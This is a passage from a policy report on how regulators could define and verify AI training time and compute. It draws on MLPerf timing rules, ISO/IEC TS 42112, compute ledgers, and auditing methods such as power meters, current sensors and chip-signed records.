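| Number and type of chips, with each change | Gives chip-days |
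| Task, such as updating weights, generating data or merging | Separates the activities |
| Hashes of the checkpoints loaded and saved | Connects the job to earlier and later versions |
| Whether the developer used the result | Separates contributing from discarded work |

Using UTC, the international reference time, prevents simple mistakes. Suppose a site in Singapore sends a checkpoint at noon on 6 January and a site in California receives it five minutes later. If both sites log local time, the California log will show the checkpoint arriving at 8:05 p.m. on 5 January, almost 16 hours before the Singapore log shows it being sent.

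Clocks can also drift, so the sites should synchronise them regularly. An error of a few seconds makes no difference to a count of days, but it could reverse the recorded order of two events that happened close together. Checkpoint hashes and step numbers help establish the order, because no site can load a checkpoint before another has saved it. Google's vector clocks also help with this, and Douillard and colleagues used them to log a run so that they could replay it exactly. Step numbers alone don't measure work, because steps can contain different amounts of data. In the method Salpekar and colleagues developed for 100,000 chips, the amount varies as groups fail and recover.

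The developer should create the run identifier before the first job and attach it to every later one, including jobs on rented chips. INTELLECT-2 used a similar system. Its ledger recorded who owned the training run and what each machine contributed, and each machine received a signed invitation containing the identifier of its pool of computers. If several runs share a pool, each run also needs its own identifier.

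Machines need permanent identifiers too. Lidin and colleagues could say only that at least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, because an identifier could pass from one owner to another.

Much of the necessary information exists during a run but may not be kept afterward. INTELLECT-1's machines sent a signal every two seconds to show that they were working, and the system removed any machine that sent none for six seconds. INTELLECT-2 stored similar signals but set them to expire. Keeping every signal would be excessive, since 14 machines would produce about 25 million at that rate over 42 days. A rule could instead require developers to save a record of each start, stop and change in the number of chips.

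A dishonest developer could still leave the identifier off the jobs at one site. An inspector might notice that a checkpoint reflected more training than the declared chips could have done, or find a checkpoint that no listed job had produced. Neither check works if the developer also falsifies the checkpoint records, so for large runs the inspector would need to compare those records with the cloud companies' logs.

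For decentralised runs, whoever admits new machines could be required to keep the records. Pluralis Research, which organised Pluralis-8B, ran a central service that approved each machine, and Prime Intellect did much the same for INTELLECT-2. But Prime Intellect has said it plans to replace its central coordinator with a network in which the machines find each other. A regulator would then have to decide, before training begins, which participant is responsible for the timeline.

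## Existing rules for timing: MLPerf and ISO/IEC TS 42112

Engineers outside government have already written rules for timing a training run, though for a different purpose. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs the MLPerf Training benchmarks, in which companies compete to train the same models as fast as possible. Comparing their times requires a clear start and finish, so the MLPerf rules settle several questions that the EU's form leaves open. In June 2026, the main international standards bodies published ISO/IEC TS 42112, a document on training efficiency. It gives guidance on making training faster but doesn't define training time.

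### When the MLPerf clock runs

MLCommons measures the wall-clock time a system takes to train a model to a set quality, as it explains in *MLPerf Training*. The clock starts when the system first touches any training or validation data and stops when the model reaches that quality on the validation data, which it doesn't train on.

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains why some preparation isn't counted in the training time. Starting a large cluster can involve a diagnostic test of every machine, and the time this takes depends on the administrators and the job queue, not on how fast the system trains. Converting the data to a faster format isn't counted either, because developers usually do it once and reuse the result many times. But companies can't move ordinary data processing into that step. For instance, if training normally crops each image in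 different ways, they can't prepare the crops in advance.

MLPerf does not count time spent on compilation, in which software translates the model into instructions for particular chips, up to a limit. The limit was 20 minutes in the early rounds. Large systems can finish some benchmarks in minutes, so compilation would make up much of the result if it were counted, although it takes up little of a long industrial run. The limit discourages companies from using compilation methods that are too slow for real work. Companies still compile before timing starts. For its 2026 Llama 3.1 8B result, AMD ran a warm-up phase that compiled the necessary programs, then fully reset the model before the measured training began.

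The measured time normally includes evaluation. In *Contributing*, its guide for benchmark designers, MLCommons recommends keeping evaluation to about 5% of the run. The clock can stop only when the system tests the model, so infrequent tests make the result less precise. A run of the GPT-3 benchmark needs about 580,000 training samples. With 14 tests, evaluation would take up 5% of the run, but a system that narrowly missed the target would have to train 7% longer before the next test. The designers chose 24 tests, which raised evaluation's share to about 8% and cut the extra training to 4%.

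Testing the image generator Stable Diffusion took so long that the designers excluded the tests from the measured time. The system saves checkpoints during training, and the company tests them afterwards, then uses its records to work out when the model reached the target. Saving the checkpoints presumably still counts towards the measured time, since it happens during training.

Checkpoints otherwise matter little in MLPerf because the runs are so short. MLCommons has estimated that a cluster of 16,000 chips needs to save a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes, and a cluster of 100,000 chips every 1.5 minutes. A seven-minute benchmark run on 8,192 chips would finish before the first checkpoint was due.

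Other benchmarks count different parts of a training job. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which tests AI systems on improving language-model training, also times training to a quality target, but it excludes start-up, compilation, the first ten updates of the weights and all evaluation. Suppose a job spends five minutes on start-up and compilation, one minute on its first ten updates, 90 minutes on later updates and eight minutes on evaluation. Its elapsed time is 104 minutes, its MLPerf time is 99 minutes and its *Auto-Research Arena* time is 90 minutes.

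### Repeated runs and review by competitors

Two runs with the same settings can need different amounts of training to reach the same quality, because the weights usually start at random values and the data arrive in random order. The early MLPerf rules therefore required five runs for vision tasks and ten for everything else. Most benchmarks now require ten, but MLCommons asks for only three runs of Llama 3.1 405B, which is expensive to train and varies little. Dell Technologies lists 40 runs for a medical-imaging benchmark in an earlier round.

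MLCommons discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. With three runs, that leaves only the middle one. MLCommons estimates that the average still varies by very roughly ±2.5% for imaging benchmarks and ±5% for others.

MLCommons also adjusts the time when a model reaches the target with less training than the reference version needs at the same settings. It scales the time up to what the expected amount of training would have taken, so a nine-minute run that used 90% of the expected training would count as ten minutes. This makes comparisons fairer, but the published time can differ from the measured time.

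Each company submits its code, a description of its system and logs with a time stamp for every important stage. Its competitors then check them. Under a 2024 version of MLCommons' review rules, the process takes about four weeks:

1. In the first week after submission, each company reviews at least one other entry. An objection has to cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break.
2. In the second week, the companies respond, and a review committee decides which objections to uphold.
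3. In the third week, the companies fix their entries or withdraw them. They may also borrow another entrant's training settings and submit new results.
4. In the fourth week, MLCommons publishes the results and the code.

Under the rules, the committee tries to reach "grudging consensus". If it can't, each submitting company gets one vote, even on objections to its own entry. The committee can overlook errors that change performance by less than 2% and don't affect the ranking. Its discussions and votes stay confidential. After results are published, any MLCommons member can challenge one if correcting it would reduce performance by more than 5%. An investigator without a conflict of interest may then examine the case.

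### A two-minute training run

MLCommons published the results of its latest MLPerf Training round, version 6.0, on 16 June 2026. Companies describe their entries in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026). One set of results is for DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China with 671 billion parameters, on Nvidia's GB300 chips.

| Chips | Training time | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
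| 2,048 | 5.54 minutes | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 minutes | 211 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 minutes | 276 |

Using four times as many chips cut the time to 36% of the original but raised accelerator-hours by 46%. Some of that increase probably came from chips waiting for each other. Large clusters also tend to process more data between updates, which can make learning less efficient. In the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark, the reference version needs 56% more data to reach the target when the batch increases from 1,152 to 4,608 samples.

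A fast time therefore doesn't mean that a system used its chips efficiently, and MLCommons lists the type and number of chips beside each result. Companies have responded to the time measure by using bigger clusters. Mattson and colleagues found that the number of chips used for the fastest results rose 5.5-fold on average between the first two rounds, which were six months apart.

The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark measures training from a saved checkpoint, not from scratch. The two-minute result is the time taken for the validation loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, to fall to 3.6 (MLCommons, 2026). MLCommons (2026) describes another new benchmark in the same round, based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS, as a "representative sliver of end-to-end training".

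Llama 3.1 405B shows most clearly how the benchmark differs from real training. NVIDIA reports a benchmark time of 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips, while Meta's pretraining took up to 89 days on as many as 16,384 older chips. The reference version of the benchmark can reach its target in 272 weight updates. Meta's run must have needed at least 975,000, given that its largest batch was 16 million tokens. Either time could satisfy a law that required reporting only "the time to train Llama 3.1 405B".

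### Why the results are comparable

Besides timing training precisely, MLPerf makes results comparable by requiring every company in its main division to train the same model on the same data, using mathematically equivalent methods. An earlier contest, DAWNBench, also timed training to a quality target but let entrants change the model and the training method. Mattson and colleagues say this made it difficult to compare hardware and software fairly.

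The quality target prevents companies from gaining speed by training a worse model. Low-precision arithmetic, for example, runs faster but can make a model less accurate, and this may show only late in training. The designers choose a target just after the learning curve begins to flatten. Earlier, quality changes too quickly for a stable result. Much later, the curve is so flat that tiny differences in quality cause large differences in training time.

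Because the logs and code are public, outsiders can check where each time came from and try to reproduce it.

Frontier developers use different models, data and methods, so a timing rule wouldn't reveal which company trains more efficiently. It could still ensure that "90 days" means the same thing at every company. That is enough for documentation and waiting periods, which don't require comparing efficiency.

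### Applying the rules to a frontier run

| MLPerf rule | Use on a frontier run |
|---|---|
| Start the clock when the system first reads the data | Works if the rule identifies which job counts |
| Stop the clock at a quality target | Doesn't work |
| Exclude start-up and compilation | Harmless once, but misleading at every restart |
| Include evaluation during training | Works |
| Average several runs without the fastest and slowest | Doesn't work |
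| Keep time-stamped logs and list the chips | Works |
| Let competitors review the entries | Needs an independent reviewer instead |

The rule for when timing starts needs the most care. It is clear in MLPerf which job is the entry, but at a frontier developer, timing would start with the first small trial on the same data if the rule were read literally. A regulator could avoid this by excluding trials whose weights don't carry over into the final model.

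The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark doesn't count the training that produced its starting checkpoint, which is fair because every company starts from the same one. A frontier developer could exploit the same rule by saving a checkpoint on day 80 of a 90-day run and timing the run only from that point.

Frontier training runs have no agreed quality target, and choosing one wouldn't help a regulator find the end of training. If a model passed the target on day 60 of a 90-day run, the MLPerf clock would stop then, although the developer would keep improving the model for another 30 days. A 60-day waiting period that started on day 60 would end on day 120, only 30 days after the model was complete. The last change to the weights is a better end point, and any testing after that date shouldn't count as training.

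Excluding 20 minutes of compilation from a 90-day run would reduce the total by less than 0.02%. But the exclusion could matter a lot if it applied to every restart. Meta's training job stopped 466 times in 54 days, so excluding 20 minutes for each stop would remove about six and a half days, which is more than the interruptions seem to have taken altogether. A regulator should therefore allow the exclusion only once, or count start-up time.

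MLCommons repeats runs to separate a system's typical speed from luck. A regulator wants to know what happened in one particular run, so it doesn't need to repeat the run, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. If bad luck added ten days, the record should include them. The regulator also shouldn't discard outliers or adjust results for unusually fast learning, because either would replace the actual dates with an estimate.

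MLCommons's unfinished rules for science benchmarks (2021) come closer to what a regulator would need for training on several clusters. When a company trains several models at once, the draft rules measure time from the earliest start to the latest stop and require a separate log for each model. However, they let the company exclude slow models before calculating the time. In the earlier two-site example, a developer who could exclude Site A would report the 60 days at Site B instead of 110. A regulator could adopt the formula without this exemption.

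MLPerf's tolerance for small errors might also be too loose for some uses. Two percent of a 90-day run is 1.8 days, which is unimportant in the EU's documentation but about an eighth of Anthropic's 14-day wait.

Applying MLPerf's rules to frontier training would require bigger changes to the review process than to the timing rules. MLPerf competitors review each other's submissions and have a strong reason to find mistakes, but frontier developers won't show rivals the code and data behind their best models. An auditor or embedded evaluator could inspect the logs confidentially instead. To check only the timing, the auditor wouldn't need the quality scores and training settings that MLPerf logs contain.

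### What ISO/IEC TS 42112 contains

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards in many fields. ISO/IEC TS 42112, *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (2026), is a 17-page document for companies that develop models and companies that supply the platforms they train on. ISO (2026) lists it as a first edition, published in June.

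"TS" stands for technical specification, a type of document that standards bodies often use when a subject isn't ready for a full International Standard. ISO/IEC TS 42112 consists of guidance. Its advice that developers of large models save checkpoints uses "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO documents, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement.

TS 42112 adds nine terms to the vocabulary it takes from four other ISO/IEC documents. The nine include "failure", "fault" and "grid search" (a method of choosing training settings), but not "training time". Under the heading of efficiency, ISO/IEC mentions reducing "the duration of model training" but does not say when that duration starts or ends.

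Some passages suggest an answer. The document places data preparation before training, and places tuning the settings and evaluating the model after it. It also warns that poor data may force a developer to retrain, which can increase "overall training duration". This implies that discarded attempts count towards the total, so a developer who discards 20 days of training and starts again for 80 would report 100 days. But the remark is advice about data quality, which is weak support for a counting rule.

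The definitions of failure and fault are more useful. A fault is a defect or abnormal condition that can lead to a failure, such as a broken chip. A failure occurs when a training task doesn't complete as expected or suffers "significant degradation in performance". A developer could use these terms in its logs to distinguish a broken chip that a spare replaced without trouble from one that stopped the job. But the definition of failure has no threshold for how much a job must slow down to count, so it's unclear whether Beam's 50-minute return to normal speed was part of a failure.

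TS 42112 also doesn't settle how to count time lost to failures. It explains that failures and checkpoints both take time, but a provider filling in the EU's form still wouldn't know whether to count a nine-day outage as training time.

ISO/IEC TS 42112 doesn't appear to build on MLPerf. The bibliography in ISO/IEC's preview lists 12 works, including software guides from Alibaba Cloud, PyTorch and TensorFlow, but nothing from MLCommons. The document's worked example is a system that recommends products in an online shop, which is very different from a frontier language model.

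The drafters took their definition of principal-component analysis, a statistical method, from a standard on surface chemistry, which they list in the bibliography. If a standards body wrote a good definition of training time, later documents could probably reuse it in the same way.

### How a consensus standard is made

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Companies, universities and government agencies usually take part by sending experts through these bodies, and international organisations can also contribute. A joint ISO/IEC committee, JTC 1/SC 42, develops the AI standards. ISO/IEC assigned TS 42112 to its Working Group 5, which deals with computational methods.

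Somebody proposes a project, and the committee votes on whether to start it. Experts then write a draft, national bodies comment on it, and the experts revise it until they reach consensus, which means that no important group maintains a serious objection. A technical specification needs support from two-thirds of the committee members who vote. A full International Standard also goes through a wider vote of national bodies, and ISO usually allows around three years for the whole process.

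TS 42112 took at least 21 months to develop. Its bibliography shows that the drafters were consulting software guides by 20 August 2024, and ISO's project appeared in a public catalogue by 14 April 2025. The draft had reached the approval stage by 26 February 2026, according to a listing by Serbia's standards body, and ISO and IEC published the document in June. MLCommons publishes training results about every six months and can change its rules between rounds, so it could have revised them three times in that period.

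### How a law can give a standard force

Following an ISO standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Legislators can copy a standard into a law, require companies to follow it, or reward those that do. US policy encourages agencies to use consensus standards instead of their own.

The EU mostly rewards companies that follow what it calls harmonised standards. The Commission asks one of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a standard that supports a particular law. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but it has to show that its method meets those requirements.

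Article 40 of the AI Act extends this presumption to providers of general-purpose models. Suppose a harmonised standard defined training time as the period from the first computation that contributed to the final weights until the last change to them. A provider who measured it that way would have a strong answer if the AI Office questioned the figure, while one who counted only pretraining would have to justify that choice.

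TS 42112 can't serve this purpose in its present form because it isn't a European standard written at the Commission's request and contains no measurement method for providers to follow. A European body could adopt a future ISO standard and add whatever EU law requires, but each stage would take time. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by 30 April 2025, and they missed the deadline. A delegated act under the Commission's existing power would probably be faster.

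### Expertise, influence and access

The main argument for a consensus standard is that it can draw on the expertise of people who run large clusters. They know which events a job scheduler records, how often clocks disagree and what happens when a job hangs. Officials writing a definition alone could easily choose an event that isn't logged. An international standard would also spare developers from measuring the same run differently for the EU and California, and it could give Chinese and American companies a common method.

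Most people with this knowledge work for companies that the definition would affect. Large companies can also afford to send staff to meetings for years, which small research groups often can't. MLCommons balances conflicts of interest against each other. For example, Nvidia's competitors have a strong incentive to object if they think its entry breaks a rule.

That balance might not work for waiting periods. Every frontier developer would benefit from an early end date, so they might quickly agree to use the end of pretraining. A committee writing such a definition would need independent evaluators and government experts with enough votes to block that choice.

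A smaller, avoidable problem is that readers have to pay for TS 42112. BSI charges £232, or nearly £14 a page, while DIN sells the same document from €114.50. MLCommons publishes its rules and results free. Developers can easily pay for TS 42112, but the price could put off journalists, researchers or members of the public who want to know what a published training time means. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. A definition of training time would fit in a paragraph, so lawmakers could include it in the law and leave only details such as log formats to a standards body.

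## Counting accelerator-hours in company records

Much of the difficulty in measuring elapsed time is deciding when a run began and ended. A record of chip use avoids some of this difficulty. The developer lists every job, with the type and number of chips and the hours they ran, and a regulator adds up the accelerator-hours for the relevant jobs. The total stays the same if the run pauses for a month or moves to another site. But someone has to decide which jobs are relevant, and that decision can change the total far more than a disputed pause changes the elapsed time.

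### DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million hours

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a simple record of the training time for DeepSeek-V3, now an old model. It divides training into three stages on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

| Stage | H800-hours | Days if all 2,048 chips were running |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 54.2 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | 2.4 |
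| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 |

The pretraining figure fits DeepSeek's statement that this stage took less than two months. The post-training figure is a poor guide to how long that stage took, because 5,000 accelerator-hours would take under two and a half hours on all 2,048 chips but more than three days on 64.

DeepSeek counted only the official training of the model, leaving out earlier research and the experiments that compared designs, algorithms and data. The company priced each accelerator-hour at $2, so its total of $5.576 million is roughly what it would have cost to rent the accelerators for the final training. Developing the model must have cost more. The table also has no line for training DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek used a model from that series to teach V3 to reason.

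To check compute against DeepSeek's reported hours, an auditor also needs to know the number format used in training. At six operations per active parameter per token, the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 2.664 million accelerator-hours, that is 343 trillion operations per second per chip. This is 35% of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which looks ordinary. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which the chip handles about twice as fast, and against that peak the utilisation is only 17%. An auditor who didn't know the format could easily suspect an error in correct figures.

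The Allen Institute for AI instead reported elapsed time for its Olmo 3 model because, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), this represents the resources better than a single dollar figure. Post-training took about nine days, partly because the team ran each stage several times to find the best settings. Those nine days include the unsuccessful tries, but DeepSeek's 5,000 hours may not, so the two figures don't show which team did more post-training.

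### Failed runs and experiments

The developer in the earlier example abandons its first attempt after 20 days and finishes the second in 80. If it uses 5,000 chips, its ledger for the whole project might look like this.

| Work | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Small experiments on design and data | 1.2 |
| Abandoned first attempt | 2.4 |
| Pretraining steps that the developer kept | 9.1 |
| Pretraining steps lost in crashes | 0.5 |
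| Generating training examples | 1.5 |
| The fine-tuning trial that the developer kept | 0.1 |
| Nine rejected fine-tuning trials | 0.9 |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.6 |
| Total | 16.3 |

The training that produced the final weights took 9.2 million accelerator-hours. Adding the hours spent generating training examples, which the European Commission counts toward its threshold, brings the total to 10.7 million, and adding the steps lost in crashes brings it to 11.2 million. The whole project took 16.3 million, 77% more than the narrowest count. The competing figures for elapsed time, 80 and 100 days, differ by 25%.

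Excluding all failed runs and counting all of them both create bad incentives. If failed runs never count, a developer can learn a lot from a large run, label it a failure and leave it out. If they always count towards a compute threshold, a developer near the threshold has a reason to keep going with a model it should scrap. Counting safety tests would similarly discourage testing, since each test would bring the developer closer to new duties.

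A developer can avoid much of this by recording every job in the ledger and marking its outcome. A law on energy use could then apply to the full 16.3 million hours, and a compute threshold only to the hours that contributed to the model. The developer should label each job when it ends, and the ledger should keep any later changes visible. Otherwise the developer could relabel a run as a failure in the week before a filing is due. The developer should also remove the "abandoned" label from a run if its weights or output are later used in another model.

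### A ledger for a whole company

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to keep a ledger of this kind for all their chips. It is part of their plan to slow AI development, in which companies would publish how they divide their compute and then use a smaller share of it to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

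Each entry in the ledger would give the chip type, the hours used and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Other details in the entry |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started in turn |
| Serving customers | Account, model, amount of text, whether the exchange feeds into training, and a transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep one |
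| Internal use of models | The same details, plus any research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, the work it monitored, and a transcript under the same condition |

One entry in the example is for a research job that used 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to run the program train.py on the dataset web-mix-v9.

The design isn't quite enough to find a particular model's training time, because research entries don't have to include the model's name. An auditor would have to piece the run together from the code, the datasets and the links between jobs. Adding a run identifier and checkpoint hashes would make this much easier, and would also solve the problem of training across several clusters.

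The company would then convert all its chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. The right conversion rate isn't obvious, because a chip's advantage over an H100 can vary by task. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips for running finished models by their arithmetic speed, memory and communication with other chips. Suppose a new chip does arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as an H100 but serves customers only 1.5 times as fast. A company uses 100,000 hours on the new chips for research and 100,000 hours on H100s for customers. Research makes up 50% of its raw hours, but 60% of its converted hours at the lower rate and 71% at the higher one. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their rates, which would at least let others see when a company chose a rate that favored it. Arithmetic speed is the right basis for the rate when the purpose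 is to check training compute.

AI and people then classify each job. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. A tool that finds errors in training code would count, for example. This strict rule leaves companies less room to relabel capabilities research as safety work, but under a cap it would also discourage safety research that happens to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard to give, and think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work that isn't counted.

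Idle chips get their own category, which covers spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use. These two invented examples show how the published summary might look before and after a company shifts its compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
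| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research. The company would pick these at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

Such a sample would be good at finding large misclassified projects. If a project takes up 10% of the compute in that group, the chance that 30 independent draws include it at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. For a project that takes up 1%, the chance is only 26% in a single report, but it would almost certainly appear over a year of reports. A reader would still have to recognise from the description what the project was really for.

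### How far the ledger can be trusted

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to get around it. They argue that even then, extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. Nobody has tried this on a real company. Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any single detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

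If the 6% error refers to all of a company's compute, a developer with 500,000 H100s could have 30,000 of them unaccounted for. Those chips would take about six weeks to run the 30.84 million hours listed on Llama 3.1's model card. A ledger might therefore be accurate enough to show that a company had moved most of its compute to customers, and still leave out a large training run.

The LessWrong essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a similar objection to checking only totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and other use. It argues for tamper-evident records of individual jobs. The essay assumes two hostile states with the best hacking abilities in the world, a much harder case than a company that risks a fine.

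Publishing the figures might make them more accurate even before the auditing is good. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would check the numbers more carefully if a false report carried real liability.

### What an auditor could compare it with

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined regulation in the EU and the UK, along with the US reporting rules that the government revoked in January 2025, and found that all three relied on companies' own compute figures. None had an independent technical way to verify those figures or to detect training runs a company had left out.

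In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) separates an auditor's job of checking that known chips did what the company claims from the job of checking that there are no other chips. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which also published Dean and Larsen's plan, so his support for the plan isn't independent.

An auditor would naturally start with the job scheduler's logs, which show who started each job, when it ran and how many chips it used. But the company controls those logs, so the auditor needs to check them against another source.

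A simple test is to compare the hours in a company's ledger with the total for all its chips. A company with 10,000 chips has 10,000 × 14 × 24 = 3.36 million chip-hours to account for every two weeks, including idle time. If the ledger lists only 3.1 million, the missing 260,000 hours are equivalent to about 770 chips running for the whole two weeks. This test works only if the auditor knows how many chips the company has, which purchase records and visits to data centres can help establish.

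For rented chips, the auditor can use the cloud companies' billing records, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates as deployable now. These records don't cover chips the developer owns, which could be most of a large company's chips. Software can also estimate from power and network readings whether a job is AI training. It was right 95% of the time in tests on ten kinds of model, but researchers haven't systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

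Power records are useful because chips need electricity to run. If the ledger lists thousands of chips as idle while the building draws as much power as it does during training, something is wrong. But a meter for a whole building gives only a rough measure of chip use, and it doesn't show whether the chips were training AI or running a climate simulation.

Sensors closer to the chip can do better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to measure the current flowing to a GPU during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the idle and inference recordings, so that anything unlike them would raise an alarm. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When short bursts of training alternated with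 permitted work, it detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of three seconds.

The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but if the rate held across a cluster of 16,384 chips, each with its own sensor, the auditor would get about 1,900 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor makes that recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of a problem.

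An auditor could also repeat some of the training. The developer records which data it used between checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the second. This is the most direct test of whether the ledger describes a job accurately, but no one has yet shown that it is secure and efficient enough for frontier runs.

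### Chips that sign their own records

The most ambitious proposal is to have the chips record their own use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that certify how much computation they have done or how many hours they have been active. A meter on the chip takes the reading, and a secure component signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The auditor uses a matching public key to confirm that the reading came from that chip and that nobody has changed it.

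Two more parts would matter for training time. A counter that can only go up would keep its value when the chip loses power, so switching the chip off couldn't erase the count. A secure clock set to the actual time would show when the chip ran. Without the clock, the record might prove that a chip had run for 2,000 hours but not whether it ran before or after a waiting period began.

Current chips already count many of their operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and users can reset them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also collects readings from a customer's chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that it covers about 100,000 GPUs, but the report is about verifying chips' locations to prevent smuggling, not measuring how long they ran. According to Nvidia, the software only reads data and can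 warn customers when their chips are underused, so it could plausibly supply hours as well. But O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on this kind of management software without making tampering easy.

| Record | What it could confirm | Main weakness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | When each job ran and on how many chips | The company controls them | In everyday use |
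| Cloud bills | Hours on rented chips | Miss chips that the developer owns | Deployable now |
| Power meters for a building | Roughly how busy the chips were | Can't identify the work | Deployable now |
| Current sensors on chips | Whether a chip was training | Need an honest recording to compare with | Tested in an experiment |
| Repeating parts of the training | Whether a job produced the listed checkpoint | Unproven for frontier runs | Needs research |
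| Chips that sign a record | Hours or operations on each chip | No working prototype | Needs research |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. O'Gara and colleagues caution that even then, a trustworthy reading from one chip might not show what thousands of chips were doing together.

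Rules that take effect before the 2030s will therefore have to rely on logs, bills, power readings and inspections. That may be enough for ordinary regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends aiming, as nuclear inspectors do, for records that reveal tampering rather than records that nobody could falsify. To deceive inspectors, a company would then have to make its logs, electricity use and cloud bills all match the same false account.

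### Where dates are still needed

A ledger is the better tool for checking a company's compute figure because it already records the number and type of chips used at every stage of a run.

How much a company should disclose depends on the audience. A full ledger is too sensitive to publish because it would reveal code names, datasets and research plans. But DeepSeek published its chip-hours by stage in a three-line table. A similar table with the start and end dates of training would show how large a run was and how long it lasted.

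If a company must wait before using a new model for capabilities research, an auditor needs to know the date the model was finished, which chip-hours don't show. The auditor also needs a ledger of compute use to check that the company kept the model out of that research during the wait. Lifland argues that this check has to cover all of the company's compute, because the restricted model could be running on chips that the auditor never sees. The ledger entries for internal use would have to identify the exact version of the model, ideally by its hash.

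A cap on the length of training runs would require knowing when each run started and ended. If the purpose is to slow development, a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research could achieve that without those dates. elifland and romeo consider such a cap about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately while the waiting period has more long-term benefits. With a cap alone, nobody has to decide when training ended, but the company and its auditor have to agree on the purpose of every large job.

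## Who should write the definition: the United States as a test case

The United States has tried several ways of deciding who defines AI training for legal purposes. President Biden gave the job to a federal department, state legislatures wrote their own definitions, and the Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. The published definitions all concern training compute, and none specifies when a training run starts or ends. They still show how an American agency might define training time, and what could stop it.

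### The time hidden in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about their most powerful AI models and largest computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary of Commerce had to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, companies had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They also had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second if its machines were in one data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

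Neither threshold mentions time, but dividing one by the other gives the shortest time in which a cluster of that size could train a reportable model:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, the same training would take 19 to 58 days. On the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B, it would take about 177 days at the speed Meta reported. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The large cluster could in theory reach that threshold in 17 minutes.

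The order didn't specify a number format, so its cluster threshold was ambiguous. The threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals about 101,000 H100 chips at the 16-bit speed the European Commission uses for them, but about 51,000 at their 8-bit speed. The owner of 70,000 H100s could therefore have argued that the cluster was either above or below the threshold.

### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

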